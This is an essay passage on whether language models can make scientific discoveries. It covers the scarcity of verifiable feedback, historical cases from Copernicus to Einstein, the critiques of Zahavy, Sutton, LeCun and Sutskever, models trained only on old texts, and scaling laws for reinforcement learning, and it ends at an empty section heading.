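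Tao calls Copernicus's theory much simpler than Ptolemy's, but Patel points out that Copernicus rejected one of Ptolemy's best devices, an off-centre point from which a planet appears to move at a constant rate, and had to add small circles to make up for it. Both can be right, because Copernicus's theory had more parts but explained more with them. Planets sometimes seem to reverse direction in the sky. Ptolemy had to account for this separately for each planet, but in Copernicus's system it follows from the Earth's motion.

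Patel and Tao probably exaggerate the difference in accuracy, since modern recalculations show that the Ptolemaic and Copernican systems had errors of about the same size. But their argument requires only that accuracy gave astronomers no reason to switch, which is still true. In 1543, a verifier that scored theories on predicted planetary positions would not have rewarded a model for preferring Copernicus's system.

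Other evidence came slowly. In 1610 Galileo saw that Venus has phases like the Moon's, which Copernicus's theory implied and Ptolemy's did not allow. But Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth, implied the same phases. Patel says that, strictly, astronomers could not exclude Brahe's system until 1838, when Friedrich Bessel measured stellar parallax, the slight yearly shift in a star's position caused by the Earth's orbit. Aristarchus had put the Sun at the centre in the third century BC (the second in the essay), but the stars were too far away for anyone to see the shift, and its apparent absence counted against him. Patel calls the period from Aristarchus to Bessel a verification loop of 2,000 years.

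That figure overstates the delay. In the 1720s James Bradley detected the Earth's motion through a different yearly shift in the stars, which arises because light takes time to travel. Kepler's tables of 1627 had already given astronomers a practical reason to prefer his approach, because they predicted the planets far better than earlier tables. They did not strictly prove that the Earth moves, since one can redraw his ellipses with the Earth at rest, as Brahe did with circles. Measured from Copernicus's book, the delay was between 80 and 190 years, which is still too long for a training run.

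Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Mercury's elliptical orbit also rotates by 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree) more than Newton's theory predicts. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, which astronomers called Vulcan. They searched for decades and found nothing, and in 1915 general relativity explained the difference without any planet. Nielsen told Patel that nobody could have known in advance that the same reasoning would succeed for Uranus and fail for Mercury.

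The history supports this, but it does not show that a check was missing. Astronomers confirmed Neptune by telescope in one night. Vulcan took longer to settle because a failed search can always mean that the planet is too small or too close to the Sun, and Patel lists the excuses that a loyal Newtonian could go on making. Astronomers had no way to decide when to stop accepting such excuses.

Training on such cases could even teach a model the wrong lesson. Nielsen's other example is the Pioneer spacecraft, which in the 1990s turned out to be slightly off course. Some people hoped for a new theory of gravity, but the accepted explanation is that the craft gave off slightly more heat in one direction than the other. Nielsen loosely estimates that 99.9% of anomalies turn out to have ordinary explanations like this one. If that is about right, a model rewarded for each correct explanation would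 learn to always choose an ordinary one, and would miss the rare anomaly that changes physics. Developers would have to give the rare cases much more weight to correct this, but nobody can identify those cases beforehand.

In Patel's chemical example, better data counted against an idea that later proved fruitful. In 1815 William Prout proposed that atomic weights are whole numbers. Most measured weights were close to whole numbers, but chlorine's was 35.5. Prout's followers blamed impurities, but chemical reactions did not remove any. They then tried half units, but finer measurement gave 35.46. About a century after Prout's proposal, researchers realised that elements come in isotopes, atoms of different mass that chemical reactions can barely separate. About three-quarters of natural chlorine atoms have a mass near 35 and one-quarter a mass near 37, so the average is about 35.5.

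Prout was only partly right, because nuclei contain neutrons as well as protons and their masses are not exact whole numbers. Chemists who ignored him lost little in the short run, since Dmitri Mendeleev built the periodic table in 1869 from measured weights. If a verifier had penalised Prout's idea in 1860, chemists of the time would not have objected, and the harm would have come fifty years later.

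Mathematics has this problem too, even with proof checkers. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, told Patel how group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, took a century to form. Joseph-Louis Lagrange suspected in the 18th century that symmetry was the key to solving equations. Niels Abel then proved that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree, and soon after, Évariste Galois developed the deeper idea behind that result. Reviewers rejected Galois's papers, which were incomplete and hard to follow. Joseph Liouville published them after Galois's death, and Camille Jordan later wrote something like a modern account. A proof checker would have accepted Abel's finished proof and rejected Galois's, even though physicists in the 20th century used groups to predict quarks.

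Tao gave Patel a more general reason to expect this. Whether an idea proves fruitful depends on what other people later do with it, and partly on accident. Counting in tens is useful largely because everyone else does it, and a different network design could have become standard instead of the transformer. No one can grade an idea in isolation when it first appears, so Tao thinks judging ideas may never suit reinforcement learning the way smaller, well-defined problems do.

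Patel also wonders whether quick checks explain why Isaac Newton's theory of gravity (1687) came so long before Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection (1859), which is easier to grasp. Newton could test his theory on the Moon with a short calculation. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so gravity there should be 60² = 3,600 times weaker than at the Earth's surface, or 9.8 / 3,600 ≈ 0.0027 metres per second squared. The size and period of the Moon's orbit give the same figure. Darwin had no such calculation and had to gather evidence from fossils, geography and animal breeding. The comparison is suggestive, but Patel also gives another explanation, which is that Darwin needed a very old Earth, and Charles Lyell's geology supplied this only in the 1830s. Alfred Wallace reached the same idea as Darwin at about the same time, which suggests that the knowledge it required had only recently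 become available.

### What scientists use instead of a test

Human scientists face all these delays, yet astronomers accepted that the Earth moves long before the decisive test in 1838. Something else must have guided them, and a model might learn it. Patel calls it a mixture of judgement and heuristics that nobody can describe well enough to turn into a training signal. Nielsen offered Patel a partial description. A theory that explains unrelated things with one set of ideas, as Newton's did for the planets, falling objects and the tides, is persuasive even before anyone runs a new experiment. But Nielsen denied that there is a standard procedure. Lorentz, Michelson and Henri Poincaré were all outstanding physicists, and none of them fully accepted the new physics that their colleagues had adopted.

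Papers, reviews and letters contain a great deal of this judgement, and a language model has read much of it. Nielsen doubts that this would be enough. He argues that scientists already know which heuristics worked before and apply them everywhere, so a field gets stuck exactly where they fail, though he admitted to overgeneralising a little. If he is right, a model that learned every good habit in the record would get stuck where the best scientists do. It would still be remarkable, because a company could run thousands of copies of it, and much useful science doesn't require solving the problems where fields get stuck.

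The historical record is also a biased source to learn from. Popular histories feature the anomalies that led to discoveries, as Nielsen noted, and leave out the many that did not. Lessons drawn from successful people can also mislead. John Maynard Keynes found the same careful method in Newton's unpublished work on alchemy and theology as in his physics, and Newton did most of both in the same 25 years. His habits of mind did not enable him to tell which project was worthwhile.

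Tao suggested to Patel that fruitful ideas may leave traces in data, such as citations or mentions at conferences. A model could learn to predict these from old papers, whose later citations are already on record. But it would learn what scientists come to value, including what is fashionable, and would probably have rated Galois's work poorly for decades.

Perhaps individual researchers don't need good judgement about theories, as long as their community keeps pursuing enough of them. Patel thinks science works partly because obstinate people defend unpopular programmes for decades, as Prout's followers did. He thinks a society of AI scientists would need members with equally stubborn and varied biases. Copies of one model start with the same biases, and reinforcement learning can narrow the range of approaches further, as Cheng and colleagues found. A developer can easily tell each copy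 to defend a different theory, but then somebody has to test what they all propose. Tao told Patel that AI has made ideas very easy to generate, so the hard part is now evaluating them. Scientists can debate one paper and agree within a few years, but they can't do that for a thousand papers a day.

### Scoring a model on results it has not seen

Published experiments are a cheaper source of feedback than new ones. Scientists have already run millions, so a developer could train a model on everything written up to some date, have it predict results published afterwards, and check its answers at once. Using the 180,000 protein structures as questions, with sixteen attempts at each, would give 2.88 million graded attempts. A computer could grade each one in well under a second, so feedback on questions of this kind would take minutes rather than 19 years. Researchers could also save laboratory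 time by skipping experiments whose results the model could predict well.

The method requires that the model has not read the answers anywhere. This is hard to guarantee, and restricting the model to older text leaves it much less to learn from. The model can practise only on experiments that somebody chose to run, so it gets no practice in choosing experiments. Errors in the published results also carry over into the reward.

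Feedback is even harder to provide for theories, because the developer has to decide which results to withhold from the model and score it on. Patel imagined a model trained in 1500 on the motions of the planets, and expected it to keep adding small circles to Ptolemy's system. Scoring it on the next twenty years of observations would not help, because a slightly refined version of that system would predict them very well. Scoring it on the phases of Venus would rule out Ptolemy's system but not Brahe's. The scores would clearly favour the Sun-centred theory only if the developer included much more, such as Bradley's observations of starlight, and a developer who knows to include those already knows which theory won. Nielsen suggested pressing the model for ever simpler explanations, using the complicated ones as steps towards them. Patel doubted that this would lead the model to the Sun-centred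 theory, because moving the Sun to the centre does not at first improve the predictions.

Tao's example of Johann Bode shows how a few withheld results can mislead. Kepler had only six planets when he found that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Bode later applied a rule to the same six distances, in which the gaps between orbits roughly double and a planet is missing between Mars and Jupiter. In units of the Earth's distance from the Sun, the rule put the next planet after Saturn at 19.6 and the missing one at 2.8. Uranus was then found at 19.2 and the asteroid Ceres at about 2.8. Tao told Patel that astronomers were excited until Neptune was found at about 30 instead of 38.8. Kepler's law held for all three bodies, but Bode's rule was a numerical fluke, and a reward based only on Uranus and Ceres would have scored the two equally.

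Withholding more results reduces this risk, so the method should work best in fields with thousands of similar measurements and worst for a theory that has to cover a few dissimilar facts. It is therefore a good way to train AI for bounded scientific work but a poor way to train it to invent concepts. Developers have also proposed learned judges and automated laboratories, which address other parts of the feedback shortage.

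Patel has since shortened his forecast but kept his argument. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but by November he forecast 2030, with 2027 possible. In June, according to his transcript of their conversation, he told Sanderson that AI would probably learn to form new concepts fairly soon, but that the training would have to differ from current RLVR. In November he still granted that AI's progress in mathematics had favoured the parts that are easy to check. Later that month, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he stood by his view that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work.

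These positions are consistent because he expects AI to automate AI research first. But a system that invented a better way of learning would still have to wait for experiments whose results it could not predict or simulate.

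## The case that language models lack something discovery needs

Better feedback would not be enough if language models lack a capacity that discovery requires. Four researchers think they do, but disagree about which one. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks language models cannot invent a new kind of explanation. Richard Sutton argues a system that learns only from examples cannot tell which of its new ideas are good. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, wants a different design that models how the world works. Ilya Sutskever thinks today's models learn too little from what they practise.

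All four stated these views before the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026. They also disagree about the remedy. Zahavy and LeCun want world models, which predict how a situation will change, especially in response to actions. Sutton doubts that a world model can discover anything without a goal to judge ideas by.

### Zahavy: inventing an explanation

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, takes his account of discovery from a letter that Einstein wrote to his friend Maurice Solovine. A scientist starts from sense experience, jumps to a set of axioms, deduces their consequences and checks those against experience. To say what kind of reasoning the jump is, Zahavy uses a classification by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, which he explains in terms of a computer program:

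- Deduction applies a known rule to a known case, as when a computer runs a function on an input.
- Induction works out a rule from many cases and their results, as when a programmer writes a function that passes a set of tests.
- Abduction starts from a surprising result and proposes a case, or a new rule, that would explain it.

Zahavy, who worked on the theorem-proving system AlphaProof, thinks that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are structurally incapable of the abduction that a new theory needs. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains that he means inventing a cause for which nobody has words yet. He grants that language models can reason by abduction when the cause is already known, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a known disease.

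Zahavy's case study is general relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of spacetime. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that every body falls at the same rate. The one known anomaly in Newton's theory was an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds a century, about one part in 12.5 million of the angle the planet sweeps out around the Sun in that time. A system that learned by reducing its prediction error would have gained almost nothing by replacing Newton's theory. Zahavy thinks it might instead have explained the drift by adding an unseen planet, as astronomers did when they proposed Vulcan.

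A tiny average error can still be strong evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that the 43 arcseconds were real, and a program that looked for errors too large for measurement noise to explain would have flagged them.

Physicists also had an error signal in the contradiction between Newton's theory of gravity and special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly across any distance, but special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. If the Sun vanished, the Earth would leave its orbit at once under Newton's theory, while special relativity requires a delay of at least eight minutes. A computer can detect a contradiction like this without any new observation, much as a proof checker detects a bad step.

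Zahavy concedes that an AI searching the literature for inconsistencies could plausibly find the conceptual clash that set Einstein to work. But he argues that finding an error is different from finding the fix, and the history supports him. Physicists knew that Newtonian gravity conflicted with special relativity, but there was more than one way to resolve the conflict. By 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had a theory of gravity that was consistent with special relativity, but it wrongly implied that the Sun does not bend starlight and that Mercury's orbit rotates slightly backwards.

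Mercury's orbit could then help to choose between the repairs. Einstein's draft theory of 1913 gave a rotation of 18 arcseconds a century, and his final theory of November 1915 gave 43. So by 1913 a program could have scored any proposed theory by whether it obeyed the speed-of-light limit, whether it reduced to Newton's law for weak gravity, and whether it predicted Mercury's orbit correctly. That is much more feedback than one would expect from a near-zero prediction error. But a check could mislead if it relied on a wrong assumption. In 1912–13 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the final equations but rejected them, because a mistaken assumption about weak, static fields made the equations appear to disagree with Newton's law. Einstein took more than two years to find the mistake. Zahavy thinks current AI could do this part of the work, and could plausibly derive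 general relativity if given Einstein's physical assumptions.

Zahavy's argument rests on one idea, the equivalence principle. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing. Zahavy believes that Einstein reached this conclusion by imagining the sensation of falling, and that a system which only handles text has the words of physics without the experiences behind them.

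Imagined sensation probably did not supply the new part of Einstein's idea. Newton had already deduced from his own laws that bodies which all accelerate equally in the same direction move relative to one another as if nothing were pulling them, so those laws already implied that a falling person would feel weightless. Einstein added the assumption that no experiment, including one with light, could distinguish free fall from the absence of gravity. Nobody could have felt that, because light crosses a lift three metres wide in a hundred-millionth of a second and in that time falls only ½ × 9.8 × (10⁻⁸)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, which is less than the width of a proton. A simulator trained on ordinary video would not contain this effect on light either.

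*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes two public replies to Zahavy. Zheng-Xin points out that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction from special relativity and quantum field theory. Quantum field theory did not exist in 1907, so his derivation shows only that later physicists could do without the thought experiment. Farmer argues that most scientific abduction may need physical interaction, but that recognising two separately developed ideas as the same thing needs only a good way of representing them. The equality of inertial and gravitational mass may be such a case.

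Balani and Panda add their own counterexample. In 1900 Max Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of E = hν, where ν is the radiation's frequency and h is a constant. They say he did so because classical theory predicted infinite energy, a purely mathematical failure. Historians of physics generally give a different account. New measurements in Berlin had shown that the accepted formula failed at long wavelengths, and Planck first found a formula that fitted them, then looked for a way to derive it. He needed no bodily experience, so the example does count against Zahavy, but he did have a mismatch between formula and data to correct.

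The two authors conclude that language models lack something deeper than a body, because being wrong has no consequences for a model while it answers. They cite results in which a model's accuracy fell from 100% to 17% as tasks became harder, while the spread of its output probabilities hardly changed. This suggests that the model did not detect its errors. But a verifier or a failed experiment can still reveal them, so the model's failure to detect them is a weak reason to think that more compute could never help.

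*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) tests part of the dispute by showing a model some of a mathematical structure and having it fill in a hidden part. In the simplest puzzle, a hidden set lies between one input and one output, and the obvious completion gives the set a single element. But the set must also have an operation that rearranges its elements, restores the original arrangement when applied twice, and leaves in place the element that the input points to. The set may have at most three elements. With one element, there is nothing to rearrange. With two, the operation has to keep one in place, so the other can't move either. The only answer is three elements, two of which the operation swaps.

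On larger puzzles built from the same idea, three models gave the obvious answer in 106 of 108 trials without the extra conditions. With the conditions, they gave the correct answer in 159 of 162 trials. Across all fourteen models, only one of 13,300 answers to puzzles that ruled out the obvious answer gave it anyway. So models can abandon a default that conflicts with what they have been told. But Shi and colleagues supplied the conditions and the form of the answer. This is like giving Einstein his principles, and Zahavy already allows that a model could work from those. Shi and colleagues say the harder question is how a model would propose the conditions itself.

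Laboratory evidence is also hard to interpret. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes Zahavy's limit as still debated, because experiments have confirmed selected predictions from hypotheses generated by Google's Co-Scientist. But generating those hypotheses may require only the doctor's kind of abduction.

Zahavy proposes giving AI a world model that it can act in. A video generator such as Google's Veo shows an apple falling because apples usually fall in its training videos, while Google's Genie lets an agent intervene in the scene. Zahavy says an AI would have to be able to cut the lift's cable to repeat Einstein's thought experiment. *Einstein World Models* (2026) proposes that a language model should call a video simulator as a tool while reasoning and then inspect the clip. This could help with problems where known physics has surprising consequences, but it is less clear how it would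 reveal physics missing from the simulator. Zahavy limits his own proposal to the physical sciences. He thinks mathematics needs the jump too, but that the simulation there would have to explore formal systems instead of physical scenes.

### Sutton: telling good ideas from bad ones

In *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a recorded talk from June 2026, Sutton applies an old joke to generative AI, meaning systems that learn to produce text, images or video like their training examples. In the joke, a researcher's work is both novel and good, but the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. Sutton argues that the parts of a system's output that come from its training data may be good, because people or nature made the data good. The parts that go beyond the data come from random choices, so there is no reason to expect them to be good.

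Sutton describes discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention, which means trying many things, seeing which work and keeping the best. Natural selection, animal learning and the scientific method all work this way. A generative model produces plenty of variation, but learning from examples gives it no way to evaluate what it produces, so a good new idea "flickers away and is lost". If a person asks for twenty pictures and picks one, the person supplies the missing steps, and the person and the program make the discovery together.

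Sutton does not apply the claim to systems trained by reinforcement learning. He lists AlphaProof and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code among the programs that have found things both novel and good. Reinforcement learning with a verifier has all three steps, since the model makes varied attempts, the verifier evaluates them, and the change to the parameters retains what worked. Sutton proposes giving AI scientists explicit goals so that they can evaluate their own attempts. The companies already do something close to this for problems with a clear test. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real* adds that it is still an open question how far the approach extends beyond programming, games and other clearly testable tasks. The argument is therefore close to the one about missing feedback.

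Even for ordinary supervised learning, Sutton's claim is too strong. An output can be new without being random, because a network that has learned a general pattern can apply it to cases it never saw. AlphaFold, which Sutton lists as a discoverer, was trained mainly by supervised learning on protein structures that laboratories had already measured. It then correctly predicted the shapes of many proteins whose structures nobody had determined. It also produces a confidence estimate for each prediction, which is a form of evaluation, though it learned to do this from examples too.

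A narrower, more defensible claim is that a system that learns only from examples can extend the patterns in them but cannot find out by itself that a pattern has stopped holding. Reasoning models can partly make up for this by checking their own work as they write, and in mathematics such checks can be nearly as good as an outside verifier. But a model checking a theory like those astronomers argued about in 1600 would have only its own judgement to rely on.

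### LeCun: predicting what matters

Before he left Meta in 2025, LeCun said that scaling language models would not lead to human-level AI, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. He proposes a design called joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which differs from a language model in what it predicts.

Pretraining can score a language model on the probability it gave the next piece of text because the model can list every possible piece. Nobody can list every possible next frame of a video, and most of the detail in a frame, such as the exact movement of each leaf on a tree, is unpredictable and unimportant.

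A JEPA predicts a description of the missing or future part of a scene, rather than the frame itself. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part into a list of numbers. Another encoder does the same for the missing or future part, and a predictor estimates the second list from the first. Training reduces the distance between the estimate and the actual list. Because the system never has to redraw the leaves, the encoders can leave them out. The encoders could also give every scene the same list, which would make every prediction perfect but useless, so the designers have to add safeguards against this.

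To make such a system act, developers also give the predictor possible actions. It estimates the state each action would lead to, and the agent picks the action whose predicted state is closest to its goal. Meta did this with a version called V-JEPA 2. Transformer reports that a robot using it moved particular objects it had never seen before on command, but that this kind of planning still works only for fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun has since founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop the approach.

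The robot result supports LeCun's claim that a system can learn something useful for action by predicting abstract descriptions, but moving objects around a table is much simpler than research. Language models also form complex internal representations to predict text, as Transformer notes, and much of science already exists as text, equations and tables, which a model can read without visual input. LeCun's supporters hope that a world model could also predict the effects of actions in abstract settings, such as a company entering a new market, but nobody has demonstrated this for a scientific theory.

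World models look most relevant to laboratory work, where a system has to predict what an intervention will do. They matter least for mathematics, because proofs don't depend on facts about the physical world. The proofs of 2026 are therefore little evidence for or against LeCun's physical argument, though they show that some research-level work doesn't need a model of physical events. Companies can develop both world models and language models, as Google DeepMind is doing.

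### Sutskever: learning more from less

Sutskever helped to start the modern era of neural networks with an image-recognition system in 2012 and later co-founded OpenAI. He expects a new age of research because he thinks models generalise much worse than people do. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, he compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world. He would expect a student who did well after only 100 hours to have a better career. He also suspected that companies choose training tasks with benchmarks in mind, which would explain why models score so well on tests and then make elementary mistakes at work.

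Driving gives a rough idea of the difference. The writer of the Transformer article needed 50 hours of supervised practice to qualify for a licence. At 30 miles an hour that is 1,500 miles, whereas Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million, over 130,000 times as far. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because Waymo's system may not have needed most of those miles for learning and a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how objects move, but even a much smaller gap would be large. Waymo's system is also not a language model.

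Inefficient learning matters little in programming and mathematics, where a model can attempt a million problems in the time a student takes to attempt ten. It matters much more in experimental science, where each attempt may take a week. In the earlier invented example, a method that let a model learn as much from 10,000 attempts as it now does from a million would cut the laboratory's 19 years of checks to ten weeks. Sutskever's complaint therefore matters most in the sciences with the greatest shortage of feedback, and solving the problem would also relieve much of that shortage.

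He declined to describe the method he had in mind, so the remedy is hard to assess, but his prediction is clearer. Shortly after the interview he added that scaling current methods would keep producing improvements without stalling, but that something important would still be missing. The results of autumn 2026 fit both parts of that prediction. On 24 November 2026 Patel made the same contrast when he said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot be his video editor.

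The video editor improves with months of practice, which researchers call continual learning. According to Patel's summary after their 2025 interview, Sutton believes that language models cannot learn on the job however far developers scale them, so continual learning will need a new architecture. Continual learning faces two separate problems. A network that learns something new may overwrite what it already knew, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A network that trains for a long time may also lose its ability to learn anything new, which they call loss of plasticity.

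In his June talk, Sutton traced the loss of plasticity to a lack of variation. A network starts from small random parameters, and that randomness is the only variation standard training provides. His group's algorithm, continual backpropagation, adds more by occasionally resetting a little-used neuron to small random values. In experiments the group published in *Nature*, ordinary networks got worse at learning new tasks over a long series, while those trained with continual backpropagation did not.

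That result concerns plasticity, in networks far smaller than a modern language model. Sutton has since made a larger claim. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 conversation, he said that the ideas behind the algorithm make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", and he put language models at about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed are aiming for a system with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. They have not built it yet, and the deadline for Amodei's forecast of continual learning within a year or two has not passed.

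### A model that has read only old texts

These arguments would be easier to settle if someone could repeat a famous discovery with a model whose training data did not include the answer. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on texts up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Patel's November list of ways to measure AI progress includes how fast a model trained on nothing written after 1700 could derive the same theory. The list also includes how quickly a model masters a video game it was not trained on, which would directly test Sutskever's complaint.

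*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to pretend it is 1911 does not reliably remove its later knowledge, especially when later events bear on a question only indirectly. Developers therefore have to train a new model from scratch. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, has suggested the cheaper option of testing an existing model on a recent discovery that should not be in its training data. Such a test works only until the discovery enters the training data of newer models, and few recent discoveries are as important as relativity.

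Several groups have trained models on old texts. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford built Talkie, which they call the largest of these models so far. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. To check the cutoff, they measured the probability the model assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. It assigned much lower probabilities to events after 1930, and the effect peaked for the 1950s and 1960s.

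The developers also tested whether Talkie could write computer programs, although nobody had built a digital computer by 1930. They showed it examples in Python and asked for new functions. It did far worse than a modern model of the same kind, and every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to an example. Given a function that encoded messages by shifting each letter, for instance, it correctly wrote the decoder by replacing an addition with a subtraction. Larger models did steadily better. This shows a little ability to go beyond the training texts, but it is not a discovery, because the examples supplied the new idea.

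Talkie can't be used for the relativity test because its training data includes texts from up to fifteen years after Einstein finished the theory. Its developers have left that test for other, larger models.

The project also shows how hard it is to run a clean test. Old texts have to be transcribed from paper, and a model trained on standard automatic transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same compute. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Modern AI could transcribe the pages more accurately, but it may insert modern facts. Old books also contain prefaces and footnotes added later, and despite a filter, Talkie picked up some knowledge of the Second World War and the United Nations. The developers also used a modern Claude model to judge Talkie's answers during reinforcement learning, which they admit introduced some anachronisms.

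A shortage of text makes failure hard to interpret, though success would be much more informative. The developers estimate that they can collect more than a trillion tokens, enough to train a model on a par with GPT-3.5, which was released in 2022. The models that first solved open mathematical problems were several generations more advanced. If a model at the level of GPT-3.5 failed to find relativity, nobody could tell whether language models can't make such a leap or this one was too weak.

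The cutoff date also matters. In 1907 Einstein published his idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, so the training data for a model with Hassabis's 1911 cutoff could include the step that Zahavy regards as the jump. The remaining work, from 1912 to 1915, is largely the kind that Zahavy already thinks AI could do. A test of his claim would need training data that stops before the end of 1907 and includes texts in German, the language of most of the relevant papers. A 1700 cutoff would remove much more, including everything known about electromagnetism, and without that there would be little reason to doubt Newton.

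The testers could also reveal part of the answer. Asking a model to reconcile gravity with special relativity tells it which problem to work on. If it then writes 10,000 theories and a modern physicist picks out the right one, the physicist has done the evaluation that Sutton considers essential. A fairer test would require one theory from the model and a numerical prediction, such as how far the Sun bends passing starlight. Einstein calculated 0.83 arcseconds in 1911, using the equivalence principle alone, and about 1.7 with the finished theory in 1915. An answer of 0.8 would prove little, because treating light as particles that obey Newton's law gives the same figure, as Johann von Soldner found a century before Einstein. An answer of 1.7 would be impressive if the number had not slipped into the training data, for example through a later preface in a reprinted book.

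## How much more reinforcement learning buys

Researchers can't run the relativity test until they have larger models trained on old texts, but they have measured how much a model's score rises when they use more compute for its reinforcement learning. Amodei's case for scale relies on each tenfold increase in compute adding about as many points as the last. If scores level off instead, companies will need new methods.

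### A curve that levels off

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question and found that an S-shaped curve fitted their results well:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

- C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, in GPU-hours.
- R(C) is the score after that much training, meaning the share of attempts that succeed on problems of the same kind as the training problems, but held back from training.
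- R0 is the score at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the score that the model approaches as C grows without limit.
- Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The values apply to one model and one set of training problems. Suppose, with invented values, that the model starts at R0 = 0.2, its ceiling is A = 0.6, and B = 1. It scores 0.236 at a tenth of Cmid, 0.400 at Cmid, 0.564 at ten times Cmid and 0.596 at a hundred times Cmid. Going from Cmid to ten times Cmid adds 0.164, while the next tenfold increase adds only 0.032 and takes ten times as much additional compute. With B = 0.5 the ceiling would still be 0.6, but the model would score only 0.504 at ten times Cmid.

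Khatri and colleagues tested the curve by fitting it to the early part of a run and then continuing training. On a model with 8 billion parameters, a fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the scores up to 100,000. On a larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours held up to 45,000. These forecasts covered a doubling and nearly a tripling of compute, which are short distances on a curve that spans several tenfold increases. In the invented example, doubling compute from ten to twenty times Cmid adds less than 0.02, so even a poor forecast would look accurate there.

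### A straight line on a logarithmic scale

In 2026 several companies reported their results with a simpler law:

R(C) = Rref + b × log10(C/Cref)

Here Rref is the score at a reference amount of compute, Cref, and b is the number of points that each tenfold increase in compute adds. Meta reported this kind of growth for its model Muse Spark, but measured it on the training problems. The result therefore shows that training kept working, but not how much the model improved on new problems. Microsoft AI (2026) designed its training for "sustained log-linear climbs" over thousands of steps, and tracked one of its models on a mathematics exam and a set of hard programming problems.

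The two laws agree over much of their range. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the straight line as an approximation to the S-shaped curve before it flattens. The approximation must eventually fail, because no success rate can exceed 100%. The table below continues the invented example. The second column gives the scores already worked out. The third shows a curve with the same starting score, but a ceiling of 1.0 and a midpoint twice as far out. The last shows the straight line that matches the first curve at its midpoint, where the slope is 0.23 per tenfold increase.

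| Compute, as a multiple of the first curve's Cmid | Ceiling 0.6 | Ceiling 1.0 | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.236 | 0.238 | 0.170 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.467 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 0.564 | 0.867 | 0.630 |
| 100 | 0.596 | 0.984 | 0.861 |

The first row shows why a short run can't reveal the ceiling. The two curves differ there by only 0.002, far too little to notice in noisy training, but one model will level off at 0.6 and the other will go on to solve nearly everything. Early in training the score depends almost entirely on the ratio of the possible gain to the midpoint (for a given B), so a low ceiling reached early looks the same as a high ceiling reached much later. Shen and colleagues ran into this problem because most of their runs covered only the early part of the curve, and they could estimate a ceiling for just one model size. A company that reports a long, straight climb has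 therefore shown that its model was still some way from its ceiling, but not how high the ceiling is.

Cheng and colleagues compared the two laws by training Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, fitting both laws to the results, and then continuing to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Both laws fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, the version trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the version trained on mathematics and code began to level off, so the straight line overestimated its scores. Forecasts for mathematics were accurate under either law, but those for coding and planning were much less reliable, and single benchmarks were more erratic than their average.

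The longest successful forecast comes from game-playing agents, which are not language models. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents on Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and explores dungeons. They could not extrapolate an agent's average score, because scores do not rise smoothly as an agent learns. Instead, they compared pairs of agents on the same set of game worlds, counted the higher score as a win, and converted the wins into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The ratings rose by about 224 points in Craftax and 241 in Starpilot with each tenfold increase in compute, and this trend held over a hundredfold increase. On the usual chess scale, an agent would beat one trained with a tenth of the compute nearly 80% of the time.

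An Elo rating has no maximum, which helps explain why it can keep rising in a straight line, but it doesn't show how close an agent is to mastering the game. Zheng and colleagues also found a stretch in Craftax where the best network size did not grow steadily with compute. They linked this to a known problem in which learning one part of a task interferes with learning another, and concluded that not every environment will have a scaling law.

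### What sets the ceiling

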